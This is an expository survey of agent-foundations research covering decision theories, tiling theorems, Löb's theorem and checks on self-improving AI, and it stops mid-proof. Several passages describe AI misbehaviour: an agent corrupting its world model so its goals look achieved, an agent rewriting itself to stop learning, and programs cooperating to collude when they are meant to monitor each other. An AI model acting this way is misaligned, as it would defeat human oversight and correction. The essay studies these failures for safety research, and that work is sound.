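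Impossible goals are still allowed, because an agent's preferences can be consistent even if it can't achieve what it wants. For example, an agent could want to disprove a basic rule of classical logic from within classical logic, and could pursue this by looking for a contradiction in the system, as mathematicians have occasionally done.

Anyone who rejects the narrower thesis has to hold that no efficient machine could have certain goals, even if a highly motivated society spent a million years trying to build one that did. Armstrong finds it especially implausible that all superintelligent machines would converge on a few goals, because designers with other goals would try to prevent it. He thinks it more plausible that people couldn't build some kinds of goals into a superintelligence, and he doesn't claim to have ruled this out.

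Miller and colleagues distinguish a strong version of the thesis from a weak one. In the strong version, nearly any combination of intelligence and goal is possible in any environment, while in the weak version, each combination is possible in some environment. An AI that gives up its goal in order to bargain with rivals is a counterexample only to the strong version.

A 2023 argument would, if correct, extend the exception for goals that refer to the agent. An AI that acts on the physical world is part of that world, so a powerful one needs a model of the world that includes itself. According to the argument, it might corrupt this model so that its goals appear achieved, instead of changing the world. To avoid this, it would have to value keeping its model accurate, which would limit the goals it could have. The argument doesn't apply to an AI whose goals concern only an artificial world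 such as a chess game.

Critics of this argument pointed out that an accurate model is useful for almost any difficult task, so an AI can have a reason to protect its model without valuing it for its own sake. They also distinguished between two goals the AI might have. If it wants its counting equipment to register as many paperclips as possible, tampering with the equipment achieves its goal. If it wants actual paperclips, it can use its present, uncorrupted model to predict what tampering would do. The model will predict few paperclips, so the AI will reject the plan, much as the realistic chess player rejects a new utility function. These objections are convincing. Self-reference may limit how an AI should evaluate its plans, but it doesn't show that the AI can't want paperclips.

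The goal test also doesn't favour good goals over bad ones. Yudkowsky makes this point in the Arbital entry *Reflectively consistent degree of freedom*. Gandhi would refuse a pill that would make him want to kill people, because he doesn't want the killings that would follow. A paperclip maximiser would refuse to become Gandhi for the same kind of reason, so both have stable goals even though those goals are incompatible. A self-improving AI that has trouble with general relativity will probably correct this as it understands the world better, but it has no similar reason to correct a desire for paperclips. Yudkowsky thinks the same is true of an agent's starting probabilities and of some decision rules.

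A commenter suggested building a system that defers to human judgement, which might adopt whatever settings people would endorse after reflection. Yudkowsky doubted that such a system's predictions of human judgement would stay accurate in unusual situations. Everitt and colleagues warn that if learning changes a realistic agent's utility function, the agent will have an incentive to rewrite itself to stop learning. To avoid this, designers of a deferential system would have to make deference part of its original utility function, so that learning what people want serves the goal it already has.

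## Testing decision rules: whether an agent would replace its own

The AI that rewrote its utility function so that Alice would trust its promise could have kept its goal and instead changed its decision rule, so that it would keep promises even when it no longer gained by doing so. To test a decision rule, an analyst describes a situation and works out whether the agent would change its rule beforehand if given the chance.

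In *Seeking Collaborators*, a call for people to work on this problem, Demski describes an agent architecture as "no good" in some sense if an agent built that way would turn itself into something else. Demski thinks this requirement rules out many proposals, including most existing decision theories. The two best known, causal decision theory (CDT) and evidential decision theory (EDT), are among them. CDT scores an action by what it would cause. EDT scores an action by the utility the agent would expect if it learned it had taken the action, so it also counts what the action is evidence for.

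### Newcomb's problem

A predictor studies an agent and then fills two boxes. It puts $1,000 in a clear box. It puts $1 million in an opaque box if it expects the agent to take only that box, and otherwise leaves the opaque box empty. The agent then takes either both boxes or only the opaque one. The predictor is right 99 per cent of the time.

By the time the agent chooses, it can't affect what is in the boxes. If the opaque box has a probability q of being full, taking it alone is worth q × $1,000,000, and taking both is worth $1,000 more. This is true for every q, so an agent using CDT takes both. But the predictor has usually predicted this and left the opaque box empty. Agents that take both boxes can expect 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000, while agents that take only the opaque box can expect 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000.

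Now suppose the agent can rewrite itself to take one box, the day before the predictor studies it. The change would usually cause the predictor to fill the opaque box, and a CDT agent takes that effect into account. It expects $990,000 if it changes and $11,000 if it doesn't, so it would pay up to $979,000 to change.

Whether an agent facing Newcomb's problem gains by rewriting itself to take one box depends on when the predictor studies it. If the predictor finished yesterday, a rewrite today can't put money in the box and would only cost the agent $1,000. An agent using CDT would therefore rewrite itself to take one box if the predictor studies it after the rewrite, and both boxes if the predictor studied it before. Such an agent would abandon CDT, but the replacement would be a modified version of CDT, which may not be the rule that critics of CDT prefer.

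An agent using EDT takes only the opaque box, because doing so is strong evidence that the box is full. It does worse when both boxes are transparent, a case that *Coherent Care* discusses. Omega, a near-perfect predictor, always puts money in the small box. It fills the large box only if it predicts that the agent, on seeing the large box full, would leave the small one. An agent using EDT that sees a full large box would take both, because its choice gives it no further evidence about the money. Omega therefore leaves the large box empty, and the agent would have done better to commit in advance to leaving the small box if the large one was full.

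### Counterfactual mugging

Both theories also fail in counterfactual mugging, a problem that Vladimir Nesov posed in 2009. Omega tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, Omega pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have handed over the $10 on heads. The agent knows these rules.

Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth 0.5 × (−$10) + 0.5 × $100 = $45, and a policy of refusing is worth $0. Once the coin has landed heads, paying costs $10 and brings no benefit, so agents using CDT or EDT refuse. Before the toss, the same agents would have paid up to $45 for a way to bind themselves to the policy of paying.

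Such an agent need never break a plan. If it reasons backwards, like the pizza customer who foresaw the dealer's offers, it knows it would refuse to pay on heads, so it never plans to pay. But it would still welcome a rewrite of its decision rule worth $45. The requirement on decision rules is therefore stricter than a requirement to carry out one's plans.

Threats work in a similar way. Demski and colleagues give the example of mutually assured destruction, which prevents an attack only if the other side believes retaliation will follow. An agent using CDT or EDT has no reason to retaliate after an attack if doing so would leave it worse off, so it can't make the threat credible.

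### Two versions of updateless decision theory

Wei Dai proposed updateless decision theory (UDT) in 2009 to remove the need for such commitments. An agent using UDT chooses the response it would have wanted to commit to before making its observations. The first version, UDT 1.0, chooses one response at a time:

π*(o) = argmax over a in A_o of E_p(u | π*(o) = a)

Here π* is the agent's policy, o is an observation, A_o is the set of actions available after o, and u is utility. "Argmax" picks the action with the highest score. The expectation uses p, the agent's prior, meaning its probabilities before it observed anything. Under other theories, the agent would first update p on o. In counterfactual mugging, tails still has a prior probability of one half after the coin lands heads, so paying scores 45 and refusing scores 0.

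An updateless agent can still learn, because its policy may prescribe different actions after different observations. Demski and colleagues illustrate this with practice tosses of a coin of unknown bias. Suppose the tosses suggest a 95 per cent chance of heads. If Omega predicts what the agent would do after seeing those same tosses, paying has an expected value of 0.95 × (−$10) + 0.05 × $100 = −$4.50, so the agent refuses. It would pay if the chance of heads were below 10/11.

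But Omega might instead average the agent's probability of paying over every set of practice tosses it could have seen, and give it $100 on tails with that probability. Committing to pay after a set of tosses that has a 1 per cent chance of occurring then costs the agent at most 10 cents on average and earns it 50 cents, so it should pay regardless of what the practice tosses suggest.

Dai later found a flaw in UDT 1.0. Suppose an experimenter asks an agent to press a red or a green button, then erases its memory of the press. The experimenter tells the agent that this is the second time and asks again. The agent gets $10 if it presses green both times, $5 if it presses red both times, and nothing otherwise. It knows the payouts throughout.

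Pressing green twice is best, but UDT 1.0 chooses each press separately. If the agent's prior gives a 90 per cent chance of red on the other press, red is worth 0.9 × $5 = $4.50 and green is worth 0.1 × $10 = $1. The agent may therefore press red both times, as it expected. Red has the higher expected value whenever the agent puts the chance of red on the other press above two-thirds. If the two situations looked identical, one choice would settle both presses and the agent would choose green.

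Dai's correction in 2010, UDT 1.1, chooses a whole policy at once:

π* = argmax over π in Π of E_p(u | π* = π)

Π is the set of all policies. In the button example, the agent compares four policies. Pressing green twice pays $10, pressing red twice pays $5, and the two mixed policies pay nothing, so the agent picks green twice.

An agent using UDT 1.0 could also get the $10 if, while pressing green the first time, it could rewire itself to press green the second time. It would prefer this to the $4.50 it expects from pressing red, so UDT 1.0 fails the requirement in this case.

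### A model of agents that rewrite themselves

In March 2025, Demski and colleagues published what they believed were the first tiling theorems for updateless decision theory (UDT). A set of properties tiles if an agent that has them isn't motivated to change them over time. A desirable property seldom tiles on its own, so an analyst usually has to test a whole design.

In their model, some actions overwrite parts of the agent's policy. Each has a counterpart that looks the same from outside but leaves the policy unchanged. For example, a robot might rewire its circuits with a soldering iron or only pretend to. To find a policy's effective version, the analyst replaces each rewrite with its counterpart and writes the responses the rewrite would have forced directly into the policy, repeating this until no rewrites are left. The effective policy produces the same outward behaviour without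 any rewriting. The model assumes that every rewrite always works and that no chain of rewrites goes on forever.

Theorem 1 rests on an assumption called Policy Fairness, under which policies with the same effective version have the same expected utility. UDT 1.1 therefore never strictly prefers a policy that involves rewriting to all the others, because the effective version of that policy is also one of the agent's options and has the same expected utility.

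The theorem allows ties, so an agent using UDT 1.1 might replace itself with a stored table of the same responses, which would do equally well. The theorem therefore shows that the design is reflectively consistent, but not that it is reflectively stable.

This result doesn't satisfy Demski and colleagues, because the agent settles everything in one computation and never has to trust a later choice. A powerful agent couldn't realistically plan a response to everything it might see. Demski and colleagues want a theorem that meets the Vingean principle, which Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff set out in 2013. The principle requires a tiling result to allow for an agent that can't predict what its successor will do, just as a programmer who can't predict a chess program's moves may still know enough about how it works to expect it to win.

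### Trusting a choice before making it

UDT 1.0 fits the Vingean principle better because it chooses each response while uncertain about the others. To prove that an agent using UDT 1.0 wouldn't choose to rewrite itself, Demski and colleagues have to exclude cases like the buttons. Theorem 2 does this by assuming Policy Coordination. Under this assumption, if another policy is at least as good overall as the agent's own, each action in that policy must also look at least as good as the agent's own action at that point. The button case violates this because pressing green twice is the best policy, but a single green press looks bad to an agent that expects to press red.

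The proof of Theorem 2 assumes, for contradiction, that after some observation the agent strictly prefers a rewrite to every ordinary action. By Policy Fairness, the effective version of its policy is as good as the policy itself. By Policy Coordination, the action that the effective version prescribes after that observation must look at least as good as the rewrite. But that action is ordinary, which contradicts the strict preference. Demski and colleagues object that the agent trusts itself only because the theorem assumes it considers its own decisions good.

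Theorem 3 requires the agent to reason about how it will choose. For example, suppose a delivery robot can charge its battery on Monday, pretend to rewire itself, or really rewire itself to take the south road on Tuesday. The expected utilities of its ordinary actions are as follows.

| Monday's action | North road on Tuesday | South road on Tuesday |
|---|---|---|
| Charge | 6 | 9 |
| Pretend to rewire | 5 | 8 |

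The theorem makes five assumptions, which for this robot amount to the following:

- **Limited Self-Modification:** a rewrite changes the response to exactly one other observation, and can't install a further rewrite.
- **Fine-Grained Fairness:** rewiring itself to go south is worth the same as pretending to rewire itself when it would go south anyway.
- **Faith in Joint Argmax:** the robot expects at least as much from charging and then doing "whatever belongs to the best pair of actions" as it does from the best pair when someone spells it out.
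- **Action Coordination:** the robot is certain that the action that looks best on Tuesday by itself is also the one that belongs to the best pair.
- **Knowledge of Decision Procedure:** the robot is certain that it will choose by UDT 1.0, though it needn't know what it will choose.

The proof compares the rewrite with charging:

1. By Fine-Grained Fairness, rewiring is worth 8, the value of pretending and then going south.
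2. Charging is the best ordinary action to combine with going south, and raises the value to 9.
3. Switching to the best action for Tuesday can't lower the value. South is already the best, so it stays at 9.
4. By Faith in Joint Argmax, charging is still worth at least 9 if the robot knows only that Tuesday's action will be the one that belongs to the best pair.
5. By Action Coordination, that is the action that will look best on Tuesday by itself.
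6. By Knowledge of Decision Procedure, the robot already knows that it will take whichever action looks best, so charging is worth at least 9 without any further condition.

Rewiring is worth only 8, so the robot doesn't prefer it. The same steps apply to any other rewrite the theorem allows. The robot trusts its later choice because it knows how it will choose, and it doesn't need to know that it will go south.

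Step 4 is the weakest part of the argument. The robot has to know that its choice will be worth 9, or else overestimate its value, even if it doesn't know which road it will take. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is, and consider it almost a violation of the Vingean principle.

The proof fails without this assumption. Suppose the robot thinks on Monday that it is equally likely to go north or south on Tuesday. Charging is then worth 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × 9 = 7.5, which is less than the 8 it would get by rewiring itself to go south. So it would rewire itself, even if it would have gone south anyway. A real machine could easily be in this position, because it often won't have had time to work out the results of its later calculations.

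Demski and colleagues also consider the limits on rewriting severe. They expect to be able to relax these limits, but not completely, especially for agents that learn from experience, because an agent can't observe all the consequences of a permanent change in finite time. The proof also requires the agent to form expectations about its own expectations. An existing framework allows this without contradiction, but it isn't computationally feasible.

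### Why the theorems need fairness

Any tiling theorem seems to need a fairness assumption, because otherwise the environment could punish agents for keeping their design. For example, a judge might read each agent's code and fine it $1 million if it uses UDT. An agent using UDT that foresaw this would switch to another rule, and a similar judge could drive agents away from any other rule. Demski and colleagues would call it fair to punish an agent for walking east, since it could walk another way, but unfair to punish it for the kind of processor it runs on.

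So whether this test rules out a decision rule depends on the situations the agent expects to face. An agent using CDT has a reason to change its rule if it expects someone to predict its behaviour after the change and the benefits of changing outweigh the drawbacks. If it never expects to meet a predictor, Newcomb's problem gives it no reason to change. The theorems don't exclude CDT either, because they show that UDT passes the test under certain assumptions, not that other rules fail it.

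The assumption may also be false of real environments. Policy Fairness does not account for the resources an agent uses to think, so it leaves out cases where an agent could behave the same way with half the electricity by using a simpler rule. People may care about how an AI reasons as well as what it does. If a regulator licensed only systems with reasoning that inspectors could follow, that would be unfair in this technical sense, but an AI that needed a licence would still have a reason to change its rule.

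*Coherent Care* defines decision problems so that they are fair in one sense. A problem can depend on what the agent would do in any number of situations, including imaginary ones, but not on the agent's source code. Demski also wants the agent's beliefs to be calibrated, meaning that its probabilities match what happens to agents that choose as it does.

Requiring an agent's beliefs to be calibrated rules out some well-known examples as tests. In the Smoking Lesion problem, a genetic lesion causes both smoking and cancer, and smoking itself does no harm. An agent using CDT would smoke if it enjoyed it. But if it knows this about itself, it can't also believe that its smoking is evidence of the lesion, as smoking is for other people. *Coherent Care* concludes that such an agent can't consistently face the problem as described. Before counting a failure against a design, an analyst should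 check that an agent with that design could face the problem with accurate beliefs.

How much this favours UDT depends on the definition of calibration. In the problem with two transparent boxes, Omega has to imagine the agent seeing a full large box. Under one definition, the imagined agent can be sure that the box is full, and UDT does best. A second definition requires the agent to know that it might exist only in Omega's imagination. An agent that updates on what it sees then has a reason to leave the small box, because its choice may decide whether Omega fills the real large one. If the small box held $1,000 and the large one could hold $1 million, a 1 per cent chance of being imaginary would be enough, since 1 per cent of $1 million is $10,000. Demski leans towards the first definition as the more general one, but could imagine the two being equally expressive.

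### Objections to updatelessness

An updateless agent that hands Omega $10 knows that it will get nothing back. Some philosophers avoid this result by separating which action is right from what sort of agent it is best to be. They can say that taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem is right even though it is better to be someone who takes one. Demski replies that an agent is a collection of decisions with a shared purpose, so good advice shouldn't make those decisions work against each other.

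A forecaster doesn't need to settle this dispute to predict what an agent that can rewrite itself will do. Even if taking both boxes is right, an agent using CDT will change its rule if it gets the chance early enough. The dispute matters more for agents that can't change their rule. Demski also sketches a view on which an agent may reasonably refuse to pay Omega if it cares only about the actual world, but doesn't work out the details.

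UDT also depends heavily on the prior. CDT and EDT use an agent's beliefs when it chooses, whereas someone has to decide what goes into an updateless agent's prior, including which mathematical facts it should know. Suppose Omega replaces the coin with a distant digit of pi and asks for $10 if the digit is odd. Before calculating the digit, the agent considers odd and even equally likely. If it sticks to that prior, it still pays after calculating that the digit is odd, although it then knows that it could never have received the $100.

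This might be acceptable if the prior were sensible, but Demski and colleagues point out that a reasoner with limited computing power can start with almost arbitrary beliefs. Commitments based on those beliefs could be very bad. One compromise is to update on calculations but not on observations. An agent that does this avoids some bad commitments but fails the requirement, because it will refuse to pay once it has calculated the digit, even though it would have wanted to bind itself to pay beforehand.

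Agents with different priors can also make commitments that clash. Suppose two updateless drivers approach a one-lane bridge from opposite ends, and each starts out believing that the other will give way to a driver who is committed to going first. Both commit, and they crash. Neither driver would have wanted a different decision rule beforehand, because an agent judges its rule by its own beliefs, and each driver wrongly expected the other to give way.

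### Agents that distrust themselves

An agent's successive selves can also fail to coordinate. *Agents Can Get Stuck in Self-distrusting Equilibria*, an essay from a project that Richard Ngo mentored, gives the example of Dean, who thinks of himself as hard-working. He would get more done if he went to bed early, but he doesn't believe he will work hard tomorrow even if he is rested. So he stays up late working, and he does the same the next night.

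The essay models each self as a separate player that cares about the agent's total reward. It shows that all of them can choose as well as possible, with correct beliefs about the others, while the agent as a whole does badly. Suppose an agent can get a reward of 2 a day from ambitious work, 1 from routine work and 0 from giving up, and counts each day for 0.9 times as much as the day before. Every self does routine work unless an earlier self did something else, in which case it gives up. Sticking to the routine is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. Trying ambitious work today is worth only 2, because all later selves would give up. The agent therefore stays with the routine, although ambitious work every day would be worth 20.

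Whether such an agent would rewrite itself depends on how much it can change at once. If it could rewrite all its future responses, it would switch to ambitious work. If it could change only tomorrow's response, doing so would earn it 1 today and 2 tomorrow, after which its later selves would give up. That is worth 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8, so it would not make the change. An agent can therefore reject every small change available to it and still have a poor design.

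The pattern relies on a threat that the later selves might not carry out. After one day of ambitious work, a self that expected the others to give up could still earn 2 by working ambitiously that day. The essay acknowledges this, but notes that people sometimes carry out costly punishments. It suggests, without proving it, that a shared identity could help an agent's selves trust one another, as when a recovering alcoholic stays sober without recalculating the benefits each day.

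### Work since the 2025 theorems

Demski's follow-up paper, *Communication & Trust* (2025), drops the assumption that rewrites are a separate class of actions with known and certain effects. In the new model, the agent thinks that any action might disrupt its computation, as Demski explains in *Understanding Trust Project Update* (2026). This is closer to how a physical robot works, since it might damage its circuits while doing something unrelated. Demski describes the paper as an incremental improvement.

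Demski has since moved away from trying to perfect decision theory, according to *Abram Demski*, a profile published by the research training programme MATS. Demski now studies agents that do update on what they learn, and models them with logical induction, a theory of reasoning under limited computing power. One reasoner represents human scientific and philosophical progress and another represents AI progress, and Demski is trying to find out when one should trust the other.

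## Testing trust in successors: the limits of proof

Researchers first studied trust between agents in formal logic, which already had well-developed tools for handling self-reference. The agents they studied act only on what they can prove. Suppose a controller operates the valves in a chemical plant, and its goal is that the main tank never overflows. It opens a valve only after proving that the tank won't overflow as a result. It can now hand over control to a successor that follows the same rule and uses the same axioms but finds proofs much faster.

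To test this design, an analyst specifies each machine's proof system and works out whether the controller could prove that its successor will act safely. The controller is too slow to find all the proofs its successor can find, so it needs an argument that covers decisions it can't foresee, as the Vingean principle requires.

### Löb's theorem

The logician Martin Löb published the theorem that limits such arguments in 1955. Let T be a proof system that includes Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers. Logicians can encode proofs as numbers, so some of T's statements about numbers are also statements about T's own proofs. Write □φ for the statement that T proves φ. The theorem is:

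If T proves □φ → φ, then T proves φ.

According to the theorem, T proves □φ → φ ("if φ is provable, then φ is true") only when T also proves φ.

Ahrenbach (2024), in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, identifies four ingredients of the proof:

- **Self-reference:** for any φ, there is a sentence ψ that T proves equivalent to □ψ → φ.
- **Necessitation:** if T proves x, then T also proves □x.
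- **Distribution:** T proves that if x → y and x are both provable, then y is provable.
- **Introspection:** T proves □x → □□x. If a proof of x exists, checking it line by line amounts to a proof that it exists.

Let φ be "valve 7 is safe to open". Then ψ is roughly "if this sentence is provable, valve 7 is safe to open". Suppose T proves □φ → φ. The proof then runs as follows:

1. ψ is equivalent to □ψ → φ, so T proves that if ψ is provable, □ψ → φ is provable too.
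2. By introspection, T proves that if ψ is provable, □ψ is provable.
3. By distribution, steps 1 and 2 show that if ψ is provable, φ is provable. So T proves □ψ → □φ.
4. T also proves □φ → φ, by assumption, so it proves □ψ → φ.
5. This is equivalent to ψ, so T proves ψ.
6. By necessitation, T proves □ψ.
7. From steps 4 and 6, T proves φ.

If φ is a contradiction, Löb's theorem yields Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. A system that proved its own consistency would also prove that if φ were provable, φ would be true. By Löb's theorem, the system would then prove φ, a contradiction. So no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency.

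### Why the controller rejects its equal

To approve the successor, the controller would have to reason like this:

1. The successor opens a valve only after proving in T that the valve is safe to open.
2. So if the successor opens valve 7, T proves that valve 7 is safe to open.
3. If T proves that valve 7 is safe to open, then it is safe to open.
4. So if the successor opens valve 7, that is safe, and the same goes for every other valve.

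The controller can prove the first line by reading the successor's code, and the second follows from it. The third line has the form □φ → φ. Since the controller also reasons in T, it can prove this line only if it can prove that valve 7 is safe to open. To extend the argument to every valve, it would have to prove that they are all safe to open, including one that would flood the tank. If T proves only truths, no such proof exists, so the controller must reject the successor. It would reject an exact copy of itself for the same reason.

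Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) named this difficulty the Löbian obstacle in *Tiling agents for self-modifying AI, and the Löbian obstacle*. A consistent agent that reasons by proof cannot in general prove that its own proof system proves only true statements.

The controller could approve a successor with a weaker proof system. Let T+1 be T plus the assumption that everything T proves is true, let T+2 add the same assumption about T+1, and so on. A controller using T+3 can approve a successor using T+2, which can approve one using T+1, which can approve one using T. The machine using T can't approve any successor this way. Starting with more assumptions lengthens the chain, but it still ends. Logicians can continue the sequence past all the finite levels, but a controller at the first infinite level still has to choose a finite level for its successor. If it chooses level 1,000,000, at most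 a million more handovers can follow.

With each handover, the agent also loses the ability to prove some theorems. In the hydra game, for example, a player cuts heads off a branching monster that grows new ones, and the player always wins eventually. Peano arithmetic can prove this for monsters of any particular height, but not for all heights at once. The general proof becomes possible with the added assumption that everything Peano arithmetic proves is true, so an agent that drops this assumption when it moves down a level can no longer prove the general result.

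### Two ways round and their costs

Some simple repairs fail badly. Suppose the controller classifies an action as acceptable if it is either safe or provably acceptable. Any provably acceptable action is then acceptable by definition. Löb's theorem therefore implies that every action is provably acceptable, so the controller may flood the tank.

Another idea is an endless sequence of proof systems, each with an axiom that the next is sound, meaning that it proves only truths. But the systems are so alike that the first can prove that its own proofs also work in the second once every index is raised by one. The first system can then prove its own soundness, which makes it inconsistent.

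Yudkowsky and Herreshoff repaired this idea by attaching a condition to each axiom. In system n, the axiom that the next system is sound applies only if n doesn't encode a proof of a contradiction in standard set theory. Each system can check this mechanically for its own number, so it can prove that its successor is sound. But none of them can prove that the condition holds for every number, because that would mean proving set theory consistent. The first system therefore can't show that all its proofs carry over to the second.

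This gives an endless chain of agents that trust their successors, but their beliefs are strange. The first system can prove that a contradiction would follow if the condition held for every number. It therefore proves that the condition fails for some number, and so that set theory is inconsistent. Hardly any mathematicians believe this, and a developer would have reason to worry about an agent that did.

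The paper's other method adds an unknown whole number, κ, to the agent's language. If κ is above zero, anything the system proves is true once κ − 1 replaces κ. If the successor proves that opening a valve is safe for κ steps, its predecessor can conclude that it is safe for κ − 1 steps. Someone outside the system can see that κ can be arbitrarily large, so the chain of successors can be arbitrarily long. The agent itself has to allow for κ reaching zero, and it isn't clear what κ would mean to the agent. The two methods show that the obstacle is not absolute, but neither gives a sensible set of beliefs for a real machine.

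### The procrastination paradox

False beliefs are unavoidable in any endless chain of this kind. Yudkowsky (2013) reports in *The Procrastination Paradox* a theorem by Herreshoff, Benja Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong about infinite series of proof systems that extend Peano arithmetic. If each system proves the next one sound, all of them have only nonstandard models, which are structures with extra "numbers" beyond 0, 1, 2 and so on. The axioms of each system therefore can't all be true of the ordinary whole numbers.

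Suppose a machine must make sure that a button gets pressed, but the day doesn't matter. It may leave the button alone today if it can prove that a later machine will press it. It reasons that tomorrow's machine will either press the button or prove that a later one will. Because it trusts tomorrow's proofs, it concludes that the button will get pressed either way, and it does nothing today. Every later machine reasons the same way, so none of them ever presses the button, even though each has proved that a later one will.

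One objection is that real machines don't have infinitely many days. The machine would also have a reason to act if waiting made the reward even slightly smaller. If pressing the button is worth 1 today and 0.9 tomorrow, the machine should press it today. The usual reply is that a person can see that the button has to be pressed on some particular day, even without a deadline, so a proof system that doesn't reach this conclusion hasn't captured ordinary reasoning. This is a good reason to distrust such a system, but it doesn't show that the paradox predicts how machines will behave.

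In *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent*, Fallenstein (2013) avoids the paradox by requiring less trust. Each system proves only that the next one is consistent, not that everything the next one proves is true. The axioms again depend on a condition about set theory, but this time all the systems are sound if set theory is consistent.

If the plant controller knows that its successor's system is consistent, it can trust the successor's proof that the tank will never overflow. Suppose the successor proved this and the tank then overflowed on day 50. A long enough calculation of events up to day 50 would prove the overflow, so the successor's system would prove both that the tank overflows and that it doesn't. The controller knows that the system is consistent, so it can rule this out and accept the proof. This argument assumes that a computer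 could in principle calculate what happens in the plant, and that only a limited amount of computation can happen there before any given day.

The method works for goals of the form "never let X happen", because a finite calculation would expose any failure. It doesn't work for the button unless the button has a deadline, because no finite calculation can show that nobody will ever press it. Fallenstein also shows that although each system proves slightly less than the one before, from some point on they all have the same strength by a standard measure. A proof-based agent with the right kind of goal can therefore approve an endless line of successors with nearly its own abilities, without holding false beliefs. Many safety goals are of this kind, which weakens the case for excluding proof-based designs.

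### Logics that give up an ingredient

All these methods keep the four ingredients of Löb's proof. Ahrenbach removes one of them, introspection, in a study of the logics that philosophers and game theorists use to model knowledge and belief. In these logics, □ means "the agent knows" or "the agent believes" rather than "T proves".

Several standard logics become inconsistent if the agent can form self-referential sentences. In S5, the most common logic of knowledge, an agent knows only truths and knows this about itself. By Löb's theorem, it then knows every statement, including the false ones. In KD45, a standard logic of belief, an agent never believes a contradiction and believes this about itself. It therefore believes that if it believed a contradiction, the contradiction would be true, because the "if" part is never satisfied. By Löb's theorem, it then believes the contradiction.

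Someone could defend these logics by banning self-referential sentences. Ahrenbach replies that people can reason about such sentences and that any advanced artificial agent will be able to too. The idea of common knowledge, which game theorists rely on, is self-referential because a fact is common knowledge if it is true and everyone knows that it is common knowledge.

Ahrenbach therefore offers two logics in which an agent may know something without knowing that it knows it. In one, the agent believes a claim only if its beliefs don't rule out that it knows the claim. The other is weaker and requires only that the agent's knowledge doesn't rule this out. Löb's theorem no longer follows in either logic, so everything an agent knows can be true and its beliefs can be free of contradictions.

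This is a reasonable way to model a person's beliefs, but it doesn't help the plant controller. When □ means "T proves", introspection isn't optional, because T can check its own proofs. The logics also don't include a worked case of one agent approving another.

### Trust without certainty

A controller that weighs probabilities can hand over to a successor without proof that the successor will never make a mistake. If it expects a 2 per cent chance of an overflow next year under its own control and a 1 per cent chance under the successor's, it has a reason to hand over. But to estimate these chances, it has to reason about how reliable its own kind of reasoning is, and self-reference causes problems here too.

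The sentence "the agent gives this sentence a probability below 30 per cent" is false if the agent gives it exactly 30 per cent and true if the agent gives it 29 per cent. An agent that knew its own probabilities exactly would know whether the sentence was true, so it couldn't settle on either figure.

Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász described a way around this problem, developed at the first logic workshop run by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that hosted much of this work. In their theory, an agent knows its own probabilities to within any margin of error, however small, but not exactly. It can then give the sentence a probability of almost exactly 30 per cent, while believing there is a 30 per cent chance that the true figure is slightly below 30 and a 70 per cent chance that it is slightly above. MIRI's *Early draft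 of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) calls the result a "loophole" in Tarski's undefinability theorem of 1936, which implies that a consistent system of this strength can't define truth for its own sentences.

Armstrong (2013), in *Probabilistic Löb theorem*, examined whether Löb's theorem still applies if "T proves φ" becomes "φ has a probability of at least 1 − a" for some small a. The usual proof fails once the agent is slightly uncertain about its own probabilities. A commenter pointed out that no other proof could work, because the probability assignments that Christiano and the others had shown to exist must violate the probabilistic version of the theorem.

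So a small amount of uncertainty about itself can let an agent avoid the limits set by Löb's theorem. But the workshop's result shows that suitable probabilities exist and doesn't give a way to calculate them. The announcement *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* warned that the Löbian obstacle would remain unresolved until someone had a computable version and a worked example of a self-modifying agent that used it. The theory also fails the button test, as do reflective oracles, a later idealised tool for agents that reason about themselves.

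Some critics think the obstacle was never a serious problem. People predict their own behaviour well enough without proving that their reasoning is sound, and programmers routinely prove useful facts about particular programs even though no general method works for all of them. These are good reasons to doubt that the obstacle would stop a capable AI from building a successor. But an AI might rewrite itself far more often than any person changes their mind. If each rewrite has a one-in-a-million chance of ruining its goals, they have only about a 37 per cent chance of surviving a million rewrites. An agent that relies on probabilities would have to make each risk extremely small or rewrite itself less often, and formal proof might be the best way to make the risks small enough.

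Demski has lost interest in the proof-based approach, partly because probabilistic results look strong enough and use devices that are less suspicious than unknown numbers or false beliefs about set theory. Demski also considers maximising expected value a better model of an agent than proving that every action is safe. Demski would rather prove safety properties of a whole system and show that they tile under reasonable assumptions. The 2025 tiling theorems for UDT follow this approach, though they also need strong assumptions.

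### Using Löb's theorem to cooperate

Demski still expects reasoning like Löb's to matter when agents cooperate. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Suppose the players are programs that can read each other's code. A program called DupocBot, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation", looks for a proof, at most k symbols long, that its opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and otherwise defects.

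Two copies of DupocBot cooperate when k, the limit on proof length, is large, even though each waits for proof that the other will cooperate. If a short enough proof exists that both will cooperate, both will find it and cooperate. The statement "both cooperate" is therefore true if it has a short proof, which is the kind of assumption Löb's theorem requires. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) proves a version of the theorem for agents with limited memory and speed, which implies that a short enough proof does exist when k is large. The result also shows that limited computing power alone doesn't prevent Löb's theorem from applying to an agent.

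In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) have since checked the theory of such programs in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step of a proof. They warn that this kind of cooperation could be harmful if the agents are supposed to monitor each other. In their Prisoner's Dilemma experiments, programs cooperated more when they had more information about each other, so developers may want to limit what one AI system can learn about another.

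### No automatic check accepts exactly the improvements

A developer could also vet successors with a set of tests, an automated reviewer or a model that scores outputs. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) models all such checks as gates. A gate is a procedure that examines a current program p and a proposed replacement q, always finishes, and either accepts or rejects q. An ideal gate would accept all real improvements and nothing else.

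Their Theorem 1 shows that no gate can do both for every pair of programs. The proof uses a very simple score. A program scores 1 if it eventually outputs 1 when run on the input 0, and otherwise scores 0. Let p be a program that outputs 0, so p scores 0. Now let q be a program that does the following:

1. Run the gate on p and q.
2. If the gate accepts q, output 0.
3. If the gate rejects q, output 1.

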